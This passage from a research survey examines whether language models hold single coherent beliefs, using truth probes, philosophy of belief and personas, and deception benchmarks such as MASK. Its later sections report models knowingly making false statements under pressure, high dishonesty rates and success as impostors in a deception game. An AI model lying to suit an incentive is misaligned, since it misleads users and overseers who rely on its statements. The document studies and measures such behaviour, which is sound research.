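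Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". All the probes did better than chance on Llama 3.1 8B, though they did worse with "or" on three topics. They report that the probes also worked on multiple-choice and trivia questions, including questions whose answers depended on information in the prompt. These results are some evidence that one direction marks truth across different forms of text.

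### Finding the judgment in a longer conversation

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in which an assistant says something true or false. They wrote the assistant's replies themselves, so the experiment tested false statements rather than deliberate lies. On two models with 8 billion parameters, probes trained on plain statements worked well when the conversation ended with the statement but poorly when small talk followed it.

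The small talk is unlikely to have changed what the models believed about the statements. The probe reads the activation of the last token, which may contain little information about earlier statements. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended every conversation with a request to consider whether it contained lies, and retrained the probes on short conversations with this ending. Accuracy on the longer conversations improved greatly. Asking the model to count letters instead also helped, but less. A probe can therefore fail in a new context because it reads the activation at the wrong position.

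Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation for each topic and format before applying the probe. In practice, someone with a single suspicious conversation in a new format would have no such average to subtract.

### When earlier text changes the reading

Earlier text should sometimes change a probe's reading, because it may contain evidence. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this with school science questions. One question is whether New York's shortest days are in December or June. Its premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there. The researchers trained probes on Llama 2 7B without any premises. For one probe, an answer's average score was 0.50 with no premises, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting premises.

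A single belief state can account for these changes, but not for the effect of irrelevant text. With the same probe, unrelated premises typically moved the score about 90% as much as relevant ones, and strings of random characters had a similar effect. With a probe trained with premises present, irrelevant text still had more than half the effect of relevant text. Some of this effect may come from the probes rather than the model, since their training data made such a difference.

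Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations for true premises towards "false" along the truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B. The scores of answers that followed from the premises fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the scores of answers that contradicted them rose. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it draws conclusions, which is one of the conditions for treating a probe's output as the model's belief.

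Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how context changes the direction itself. They told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support a statement in one prompt and to reject it in another, with and without a relevant text. For each statement and layer, the "truth vector" is the activation for the response that was actually true minus the activation for the false one. Two numbers compare the vector with context (v꜀) to the vector without it (v₀):

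angle = arccos[(v꜀ · v₀) / (|v꜀| |v₀|)]

relative magnitude = |v꜀|² / |v₀|²

In early layers, the two vectors were nearly at right angles, as two random directions in such a large space would be. They were most similar in the middle layers but never fully aligned. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, text that contradicted what the model had learned rotated the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did. The relative magnitude in that layer was between 1.01 and 1.34 for Llama, so context made the vector up to about 16% longer. For Mistral, the relative magnitude fell as low as 0.85 on one dataset.

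However, both numbers would be the same if every truth label in the dataset were wrong. For a true statement, the vector is the activation for supporting it minus the activation for rejecting it. For a false statement, the subtraction is reversed, which flips both v꜀ and v₀ but doesn't change the angle between them or their lengths. The numbers therefore measure how context changes the difference in activations between agreeing and disagreeing when instructed to, which may or may not involve a judgment about truth.

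Averaging the vectors over many statements does make the labels matter. Adarsh and colleagues steered the four models with averaged vectors and reversed almost all the answers in three of them, with and without context.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a truth reading can change. Over a conversation, claims related to it could move from the "factual" side of a direction to the other side, or the reverse, while generic facts mostly stayed where they were. Pushing the activations along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. This may be because the conversation gives the model a role to play, and the activations come to represent what is true for that role.

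Some beliefs are more stable than others. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* used probes to estimate how well a belief persists given other information. Median stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. When a user repeatedly challenged beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones changed more in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) also found large differences in internal stability among correct answers from 16 models. Within a model, more stable answers were generally more likely to remain correct when the question was asked in new ways.

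### Measuring coherence with several probes

A single CCS probe checks one rule, on one layer. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, propose training probes on several layers and applying them to several wordings of several related claims. If the scores are q₁, …, qₙ, their incoherence is the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities:

L* = min Σᵢ ℓ(pᵢ, qᵢ), over all coherent p₁, …, pₙ

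The function ℓ measures how different two probabilities are. Suppose ℓ(p, q) = 2(p − q)², and a model scores a claim at 0.7 and its negation at 0.5. The nearest coherent values are 0.6 and 0.4, so L* = 2 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.04. This equals (0.7 + 0.5 − 1)², the consistency term in CCS. L* also covers rules such as P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Using several probes makes it possible to tell uncertainty from conflict. Suppose probes on three layers all give the poverty claim 0.6. They agree, so L* is zero and the model may simply be unsure. If they give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the average is still 0.6 but L* is 0.48. Hess and Levine suggest that a model's beliefs come from a set of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict, and that each probe may detect one of them. A large L* could then mean that the model has no belief about these claims. It could also mean that the probes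 found the wrong features, for example if one detects negation rather than truth.

A small L* would be weak evidence on the claims used for training, since the training minimizes incoherence. It would be stronger evidence on new claims, and stronger still if the scores came from different conversations. Even then, the coherent beliefs could belong to a character such as Alice.

The nearest coherent belief also depends on the choice of ℓ. If two probes assign the same claim credences of 0.5 and 0.99, minimizing the squared difference gives a combined credence of 0.745. Another standard choice, which averages the log odds, gives 0.91. When probes disagree this much, the combined credence partly reflects the choice of ℓ, not just the model's activations.

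### One belief in a changing code, or several judgments

Suppose a probe trained on conversations with students scores the poverty claim 0.9 in those conversations and 0.2 in the press office conversation. The model may have the same belief in both settings but encode it differently, which makes the probe's press office score inaccurate. Or the press office setting may lead the model to a different judgment.

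To help distinguish these explanations, a researcher could train a second probe inside press office conversations, using facts unrelated to the office, such as capital cities. If the student probe fails on those facts while the new probe gets them right and gives the poverty claim about 0.9, the belief is probably the same and the code has changed. If both probes are right about capital cities and give the poverty claim about 0.2, a general change of code can't explain the difference. The flips that *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports look more like the second case, because generic facts kept their readings.

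But a retrained probe could be reading the view of a role the model is playing, such as a press officer. The model's own view and the press officer's would be the same on capital cities, so training the probe on those facts can't separate them. To find out whether the two readings depend on a common belief, we would have to change something both conversations share and see whether both readings change.

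One way is to open both conversations with the same question, whether the poverty rate was above 11%, and only then introduce the student or the press office. Later text can't affect the activations for that question, so they would be identical in both conversations. The researcher could shift them towards "false", as Schouten and colleagues did with premises, and use a separate probe to read the later judgment in each conversation. If both judgments depend on a common belief, both readings should fall, along with the readings for claims that follow from that belief. A shift of the same size in a random direction should change the readings much less. If only the student reading fell, the press office judgment would not depend on whatever the researcher had changed.

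If neither reading changed, we would learn little, because the model might work out the answer again from its weights after the opening sentence. The researcher could then edit the weights until the model's answer to students changed, and test the press office conversation without further editing. If that reading changed too, while unrelated facts stayed the same, both judgments would probably draw on the same stored information. They could still be separate judgments that reach different conclusions from that information.

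## Whether inconsistent answers rule out belief, and who would hold it

In separate conversations, Gemini gave probabilities for a Democratic and a non-Democratic win that added up to more than 100%. We could describe this as one belief that Gemini reports badly, as two conflicting beliefs, or as no belief. Better measurements would help us choose, but the choice also depends on what counts as a belief and on whether the belief belongs to the model, the conversation or a character that the model plays.

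### How much coherence belief requires

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it lets us predict its behaviour well enough. Donald Davidson and David Lewis, two philosophers in this tradition, argued that an interpreter has to be charitable. If we don't know someone's language, we can only begin to match her words to the world by assuming that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Davidson thought that her beliefs must also largely fit together, because isolated "beliefs" that don't cohere would not be beliefs. Lewis's version of charity leaves more room for error, since we attribute to people the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training.

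The philosophers who found that probes failed on negated statements later adapted these ideas to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think that a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal its beliefs, so they look for an internal representation that plays the role of belief. They propose four standards:

| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
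|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on settled questions that the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and rewording doesn't change it | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get different credences |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding it works on every subject | The direction for "true" reverses between cities and numbers |
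| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Marking "Umbrellas keep people dry" as false has no effect on the model's advice for a rainy day |

All four are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, but are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful. Uniformity is included partly for the researcher's convenience. In their view, a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

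They leave open how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its beliefs at another. If the beliefs belong to the model, two conversations are readings of the same beliefs and should cohere, but they need not if each conversation has its own beliefs.

### Goldstein's argument that incoherence is built in

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that more training cannot make a model's answers fully coherent. He assumes that an ideal model's token probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning that they reflect the probabilities of the propositions the words express. For example, the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?".

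Take two claims, A and B, that can't both be true. Suppose that, when someone asks how likely they are, the model divides its probability among three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. If the decoder always takes the most probable answer, the model will give 30% for A and 40% for B, as in hypothesis 1. But hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30% for "A or B", and their combined weight is 0.6, so the model will answer 30% instead of 70%. If it trades $100 bets at these prices, it buys the bets on A and B for $70, sells the bet on "A or B" for $30, and loses $40 whatever happens. Random sampling doesn't make the answers coherent, because the model will then give different answers to the same question.

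The same problem affects choices. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. Between two options, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.6. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with hypotheses in place of voters. We could charge the model a small fee for each swap and bring it back to the option it started with.

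The argument works only if the model is quite uncertain. If one hypothesis had more than half the weight, the most probable answer would always come from that hypothesis and the answers would cohere. Goldstein expects models to stay uncertain because training on text rewards them for spreading their probability over several continuations. In practice, models often put nearly all their probability on one answer. GPT-OSS-120B's answers about the stock hardly varied between runs but were still slightly incoherent, so Goldstein's mechanism probably does not explain most of its errors.

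Even where the mechanism applies, the incoherent answers it produces are not evidence against a single belief state, because in the example they all come from one coherent table of hypotheses. Goldstein points out that a person who was unsure about the chances in this way would average them, which gives 0.21 for A, 0.25 for B and their sum, 0.46, for "A or B". A researcher could do the same for the model by asking each question many times and averaging the stated probabilities. If the averages are coherent when the individual answers aren't, the incoherence comes from how the decoder picks an answer.

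Goldstein thinks the incoherence may still mean that models have no beliefs. When people depart from ideal rationality, we can explain their behaviour as an attempt to get what they want, plus noise or particular biases. He argues that a model's outputs are better explained by its token probabilities. However, the firing of neurons also explains what people do, and we still attribute beliefs to people because this lets us predict far more with far less information. In Smolin and Wilder's results, one number per case predicted how the best models reported, decided and bet, which looks much like a belief plus noise. On an interpretationist view, this is some evidence for belief, though only for one question at a time.

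### The reply that people are incoherent too

People break the rules of probability, and their preferences may sometimes be circular, but we still think they have beliefs. So incoherence alone can't show that a model has none. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks norms that apply to her, while a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it.

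Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether the norms apply to a model depends on what its internal states are for. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. A base model has only learned to predict text, so the purpose of its internal states is to make good predictions, and a false state can serve that purpose perfectly well. On their view, a base model therefore has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Training that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new purpose, and they can then become beliefs.

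This reasoning makes belief depend on details of training that are hard to establish. Human raters reward what they think is true, so one could equally say that the states' new function is to produce answers that raters approve of. The two functions can require different answers when raters are wrong or can't check, which are exactly the cases that matter for safety.

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) go further in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think*, arguing that thinkers are rational by nature and that ChatGPT does not think because it fails to respond correctly to its evidence. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that models may still think, but only by association. The single-belief assumption would fit a purely associative mind poorly, since any change of wording could bring up a different answer.

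The comparison with people is also limited, because a person who notices that two of her beliefs conflict usually changes one, and the change lasts. A model can correct itself within a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights, so the conflict may recur.

### Belief in fragments

Lewis described an inconsistency in his own beliefs in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, each consistent, and he drew on different fragments in different situations. One fragment included the belief about the street, another included the belief about the railway, and both included the belief that the two were parallel, so he never believed all three at once. When he put the fragments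 together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

Robert Stalnaker similarly proposed in *Inquiry* (1984) that a person can act on one belief state in some situations and a different one in others. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo turned this idea into a decision theory in *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022). They represent a state of mind as a family of credence functions, each of which applies in different choice situations.

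In the notation of probability, a model with one belief state has

credence in A in context c = P(A | evidence in c)

while a fragmented model has

credence in A in context c = Pₖ(A | evidence in c)

where k is the fragment that context c activates. Fragmentation gives up the single table of credences and keeps the rest. Each Pₖ is coherent, responds to evidence and can guide choices. If the student's question and the press office setting activate different fragments, the model could have a credence of 0.95 that the US poverty rate was above 11% in one conversation and 0.1 in the other. Both would be beliefs, and neither would be more real than the other.

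Fragments can also differ in what information they make available. Goldstein mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could use that information for some purposes but not to answer who the first woman in space was.

If every context can have its own fragment, fragmentation is compatible with any set of answers. Suppose we ask a model the same ten questions in each of 20 contexts. With one fragment per context, we need 200 credences to describe 200 answers, so the hypothesis predicts nothing. With two fragments, we need only 20 credences and a label for each context, and we can then test the fragments on new questions and on bets as well as statements. Fragmentation is a serious hypothesis about a model only if a few fragments are enough and we can tell in advance which one a context will activate.

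A contextuality test would detect only some kinds of fragmentation. If each conversation activates a random fragment regardless of the questions asked, the answers will be noncontextual, because averaging the fragments gives a single joint distribution. Contextuality can appear if the questions determine which fragment is active. For example, each pair of three yes-or-no questions might activate a different fragment, in which the answers to that pair always differ. Each fragment would be coherent, but no joint distribution could reproduce the results for all three pairs, because at least two of the three answers must match.

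### The weights, the conversation or a persona

Most elicitation methods treat the model as the believer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes three objections from David Chalmers: a model is an abstract function, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. Only the last objection matters much for elicitation, since researchers could use a stable belief in the weights whether or not it belonged to an abstract object. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman also deny that the model is the believer. As interpretationists, they look for something whose behaviour we can predict with a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely.

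Chalmers favors the conversation as the holder of beliefs. In the abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, he argues that we talk to virtual entities that are bound to "conversation-based memory threads" and have at least "quasi-beliefs". He compares them to the characters in the television series *Severance*, whose memories at work are cut off from their memories at home. Goldstein similarly distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. His argument casts doubt on whether the agent of the model has beliefs, but the agent of the context can use its earlier answers to keep later ones coherent. He asks, though, whether a person would have beliefs if her bets were coherent only because she remembered the earlier ones and stuck to them.

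Jonathan Birch thinks the conversation partner is an illusion, because only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the view that the characters in conversations can have minds. Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch that vectors inside the model also link the steps. The model stores these vectors for every token at each layer and can use them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, predicting a token after 100 earlier ones draws on 64,000 of these links, each carrying 128 numbers. The links can carry something like an intention. When Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the next line, and the stored vectors then helped steer the line towards that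 word.

The stored vectors contain more information than the visible text, but the same model can rebuild them almost exactly from the transcript, and servers often do this. So copying a conversation also copies whatever beliefs it had, which supports the practice of questioning a model in a copy. If a company switches to a different model partway through a conversation, the new model builds its own vectors from the same text. Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same conversation partner, while Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind has taken over.

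Beckmann and Butlin's other candidate is the persona, a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that a model can take on repeatedly. A persona could have beliefs within one conversation or across all of a model's conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters from text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Personas seem to have a fairly simple structure inside models. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers had models play 275 roles and recorded their activations. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. Beckmann and Butlin also suggest that what the truth direction marks as true depends on the persona,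 which fits the flips in "factual" readings during conversations.

A sceptic can accept all this and say that the model only simulates believers, much as a novelist can write a convincing flat-earther without believing that the earth is flat. Dung and Thormann (2026) discuss a model that describes its racing heart and sweating palms, although it has neither. On this role-play view, the model's statements of belief may also describe something it doesn't have.

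But to simulate people with different opinions well, a model also needs to keep track of the facts. Suppose a story mentions that a cat has slipped out of its basket while everyone in the room thinks it is still inside. To predict what they find when they lift the lid, the model has to represent the fact that the basket is empty separately from what anyone thinks. Simulation is therefore compatible with a shared representation of the facts. Hofweber and colleagues would not call this representation a belief if it served only to predict text, but a researcher could still use it to detect false statements if it were stable enough.

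The proposals make different predictions:

| Who has the belief | Where answers should agree | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | In every conversation, apart from noise and the effect of evidence in the prompt | Steady disagreement that no evidence explains |
| One conversation | Within that conversation | Unprompted changes of mind within it |
| A persona | In all conversations with that persona | Steady disagreement between conversations with the same persona |
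| No one, because the model only simulates speakers | Where the simulated speakers would agree | A view that stays the same whichever speaker the model simulates |

Gemini's incoherent forecasts are a problem for attributing beliefs to the persona as well as to the model, because the persona was presumably the same helpful assistant in every conversation. Attributing beliefs to each conversation separately would allow the forecasts to disagree, but it doesn't explain why separate conversations agreed in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. Beliefs aren't always stable within a conversation either. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that a model's truthfulness could stay constant through an interaction in some contexts but mirror its earlier answers in others.

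No row of the table fits all the evidence, and researchers may not need to choose a single row for every purpose. *The Artificial Self* argues that the instance, the model and the persona are all coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity. For elicitation, who holds the belief may depend on what the model is asked. A model that gives the same capital for France in every language and role behaves as if the belief belonged to the weights. If the model has to work out a forecast each time, it is safer to attribute the belief to the conversation and not expect it to hold in the next one.

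### Whether a constraint on speakers applies to beliefs

If beliefs differ between contexts, we would like to know which differences are reasonable. In *Constraining Meanings With Contextuality*, de Barros, Montemayor and colleagues propose a Contextuality Principle for human conversation, in which speakers use context to narrow down what an utterance could mean, and the order of the contexts can change the result. The researchers formalize this with Contextuality-by-Default, which they argue places rational constraints on speakers. They also describe the principle as "not normative", in that it limits how we can explain conversations and does not tell speakers what to do. They do not claim that speakers work out the mathematics in their heads.

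In one of their examples, Bob and a friend each say "I went to the beach yesterday". Bob went, but his friend didn't, so the same sentence is both true and false. The contradiction disappears once we label the sentence with its speaker and time, because the two utterances express different propositions. Contextuality-by-Default labels answers in a similar way.

For belief, this labelling is a useful first check, because the student and the journalist may not be asking the same thing about poverty. The official US rate for 2020 was above 11%, but the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which counts government benefits such as stimulus payments, was about 9%. A model that used the official measure for the student and the supplemental one for the journalist could truthfully answer yes to one and no to the other. But if both questions are about the official rate, the two answers contradict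 each other, and labelling them only records the disagreement.

Order also matters differently for meaning and belief, so an order effect that is normal in conversation can be a mistake in belief. In "Anna rang Beth. She was upset", the first sentence affects whom we take "she" to mean, and it could not do so if it came second. But someone who reads two reports about poverty and updates by Bayes' rule should reach the same credence whichever she reads first, unless the order itself is evidence.

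A model that contradicts itself in the same way every time passes a contextuality test, so the test does not detect such mistakes. The rational constraints on belief are still the probability axioms and Bayes' rule. To apply them, we first have to decide whether two conversations have one believer or two.

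## Telling deception from confusion and from the lack of a single belief

Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark tests for lies by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure. AI companies now use it to report on their own models. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), for example, defines deception as the rate at which the model knowingly makes false statements, and measures it with MASK.

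### How MASK labels an answer as a lie

MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition whose truth is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure is:

1. Give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a realistic situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as writing a press statement. Record the model's statement, S.
2. With only the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", ask about the proposition directly, three separate times.
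3. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, also ask two related questions whose answers should fit.
4. Have another language model convert each reply into a definite answer, or mark it as noncommittal.
5. If the neutral answers agree, take them as the belief, B. The example is a lie if S differs from B and honest if they match.

If the neutral answers conflict or the model doesn't know, MASK records that the model has no belief, and the example can't count as a lie. Evasive replies under pressure don't count as lies either. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), so no-belief cases and evasions both raise it. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They relied on choosing situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, rather than testing for intent.

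These are some of the original results, in percent:

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | At least one lie in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 |

Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest lie rate of any model tested, and so the best honesty score. But when it had a belief and took a position under pressure, it lied almost half the time, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its score was good mainly because it was evasive or had no steady belief. When a reader raised this, Ren and colleagues replied that dropping the examples where a model had no steady belief would mean comparing models on different sets of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87)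 but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The correlation with honesty weakened but did not disappear when Ren and colleagues left out the no-belief examples.

### What the consistency checks rule out

Three matching answers are a fairly weak test of a steady belief. Suppose a model says yes to a question with probability p, whatever the prompt. The chance that it gives three matching neutral answers and then a different one under pressure is

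p³(1 − p) + (1 − p)³p

This rate is 11% when p is 0.8 and at most 12.5% for any p, and the two related questions should lower it further. Some of the answers MASK counts as lies may therefore come from random sampling, but sampling alone can't produce lie rates of 40% or 60%.

The ten-attempt results also suggest that most of the lies are not random. If GPT-4o had been equally likely to lie on every example, ten attempts would have produced at least one lie on 99.7% of them, but they did so on only 63%. Part of the gap comes from examples on which the model had no belief. Even so, it must have lied fairly reliably on some examples and hardly ever on others.

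But consistent answers don't distinguish deception from a context-dependent belief, or from a misreading that happens every time. All of MASK's neutral questions share one short instruction, so the checks can't detect a belief that is stable under that instruction but changes in other contexts.

Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied in its earlier answers. Its replies matched the labels 83.6% of the time. This is weaker evidence of deception than it seems, because a model that had believed its statement while in the role would report lying just as readily. Once out of the role, it can compare that statement with what it now says is true, which nearly repeats the neutral question.

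MASK's labels for individual answers have a more basic problem. Smith and colleagues had a language model read whole transcripts and judge whether they contained lies. Its judgments often differed from MASK's, typically because it found lies in transcripts that MASK had labelled honest. When Smith and colleagues read the transcripts themselves, they frequently agreed with the model. MASK checks only one proposition per example, so it can miss a false statement about something else. Smith and colleagues consider this less of a problem for comparing how often different models lie.

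### Higher scores since 2025

Scores have risen sharply for some models. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on the 500 private examples, gives an honesty score of 95.3% to Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning and 60.1% to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.3%.

Other models did not improve in the same way. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results for seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern of less honesty with more computation, but two were much more honest than the pattern predicts. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), Gemma 4 26B scored 55 on MASK and Kimi K2.5 scored 58, but when they played the impostor in a social deduction game, Gemma won 36.5% of the time and Kimi won 66.7%. A MASK score measures how readily a model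 makes false statements under pressure, but it is a poor guide to how well the model deceives.

A high score is also evidence about belief. If a model gives the same answer under pressure as in a neutral conversation, its answers are at least stable across those two contexts. But the score also counts evasions, which weakens this evidence. Scale Labs reports that evasive and no-belief responses made up roughly 25–35% of the total across models.

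*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above the 50% limit in xAI's own framework. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a rate of 0.67%, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 1.90%. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, because the two later figures are from a modified test, MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Without results for the newer models under the old scoring, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to greater honesty.

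### When a probe and an output disagree

An older way to look for lies is to compare a model's output with a probe. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked what such disagreements consist of. They studied two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions, and compared the probability that each method gave to the right answer:

| Type of disagreement | Probe's probability for the right answer | Output's probability for the right answer |
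|---|---|---|
| "Deception" | Above 2/3 | Below 1/3 |
| Confabulation by the model | Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Below 1/3 |
| Heterogeneity | Above 2/3 | Between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Heterogeneity | Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Above 2/3 |

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe gives "yes" only a 10% chance of being correct. This fits the definition of "deception", but Liu and colleagues put the word in quotation marks and say the pattern is not enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

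Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three sets and common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probes also made many confident errors. GPT-J's outputs on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, about chance, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and suspected that a better one would have changed the results, especially on CREAK. A fine-tuning result supports this. After GPT2-XL was trained on correct question–answer pairs, its outputs on CREAK were 4 percentage points more accurate than the probe of the original model. The original outputs were probably poor because of confusion, in the sense that the model didn't handle the task well.

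On science questions, GPT-J's outputs were right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. Each method therefore had some information the other lacked. Liu and colleagues think most disagreements between the two come from different routes to a prediction within the model. Their view is close to the idea that the model has no single belief, but averaging two noisy readings of one belief would also improve accuracy.

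### Inferring deception from inconsistency

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Wu, Du and colleagues object to treating a model's answer to a neutral prompt as honest. They looked for deception in puzzles that have a provable answer and don't pressure the model to deceive. Each puzzle lists facts about invented people, such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", and asks whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. Some chains are complete and others are missing one link.

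They calculated two scores. The intention score measures whether a model favours one kind of answer:

ρ = log [P(correct | complete chain) / P(correct | broken chain)]

The behaviour score, δ, is the probability that the model wrongly answers a question about a broken chain and then, in the same conversation, correctly answers a shorter question about the same missing link. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the shorter question as the model's belief and the answer to the longer one as what it chose to express. They asked every question in a reversed form as well ("cannot contact") and combined the results to cancel any preference for the word "yes".

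They accept that neither score is enough alone, since a high ρ could come from a systematic mistake and a high δ could come from guessing. But they consider high values of both strong evidence of deception. In 16 models, the two scores generally rose together as the chains got longer, with a correlation above 0.7.

However, a confused model can also score high on both. Suppose a model can follow 40% of long chains, assumes the rest are complete, and always gets the short question right. It will be right about every complete chain and 40% of the broken ones, so ρ = log(1/0.4) = 0.92 and δ = 0.6. Reversing the question doesn't change these scores, because the model assumes that the chain is complete, not that the answer is "yes". As the chains get longer and the model follows fewer of them, both scores rise, so we would expect them to correlate. A competent liar would also be unlikely to contradict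 its lie in the next answer.

In one test that bears on motive, Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed. This moved ρ towards claiming a path but barely changed δ, which depended mostly on the length of the chain. If δ measured lying for a purpose, we would expect a stronger purpose to raise it. The prompt may have hidden this effect by pushing the short answer in the same direction, but δ seems to reflect the difficulty of the task more than deception.

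### Confident answers that change easily

A model can also abandon a steady answer when it has no reason to deceive. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Qwen3 30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 samples, but its accuracy on the same questions fell to 33.8% when the prompts included interfering text. For example, it always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched when other agents in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis. Without the interfering text, all 995 answers would have passed a check that repeats the question three times.

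The alternative measure, neighbour consistency, uses about eight related facts per question. If p₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and p₁, …, pₘ are the figures for the related questions, then

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

A model that always answers the main question and two of four related questions correctly, and answers the other two correctly half the time, scores 0.71.

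The experiments compared the 35% of steadily answered questions with the highest neighbour-consistency scores to the 35% with the lowest. After slight interference from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% in the high group and 28.8% in the low group. For the version that reasons first, it fell by 11.3% and 22.6%. Neighbour consistency therefore helps predict which answers will last, but it is far from a guarantee. A high score also requires correct answers, so a model with coherent false beliefs would score close to zero.

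Agreement among other agents is some evidence, so a model with a single belief may reasonably revise it in response. But accuracy also fell when the interfering text contained only true facts about the wrong person. MASK excludes prompts that claim to offer new evidence, but a press office prompt could still mention related facts that shift the answer away from B.

### What each explanation predicts

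If a model contradicts itself between two contexts, we can change one thing at a time and see what happens to the answers:

| Change | Deception | Confusion | No single belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the incentive but keep the setting | The answer changes to suit the new incentive | Little effect | Little effect, unless the incentive itself brings out a different answer |
| Resample | Mostly the same answer within each context | Varied answers if the cause is chance, steady ones if the model misreads the question | Mostly the same answer within each context |
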